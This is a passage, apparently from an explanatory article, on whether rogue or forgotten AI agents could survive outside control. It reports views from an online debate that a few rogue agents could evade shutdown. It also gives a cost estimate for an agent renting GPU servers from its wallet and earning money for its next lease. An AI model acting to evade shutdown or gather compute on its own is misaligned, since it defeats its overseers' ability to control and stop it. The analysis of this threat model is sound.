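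Even those who doubted that every rogue agent could be shut down accepted that governments and companies could limit the scale of rogue operations. They didn't expect rogue agents to get even 5% of the world's GPUs, and thought the supply available to them would shrink as controls improved. Under either side's view, a small number of rogue agents could survive.

A forgotten agent isn't hiding and has only one wallet and perhaps one host, so it is much easier to stop than the agents in this debate. The cost of Qureshi's route matters more for it than the controls do. A rough estimate in the online debate was that a very large model might need eight to 12 servers, each with eight high-end GPUs. At an assumed $20 an hour per server, eight servers would cost $3,840 a day and empty a $600 wallet in less than four hours. A smaller model would cost far less to run but would probably be worse at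 earning money for its next lease.
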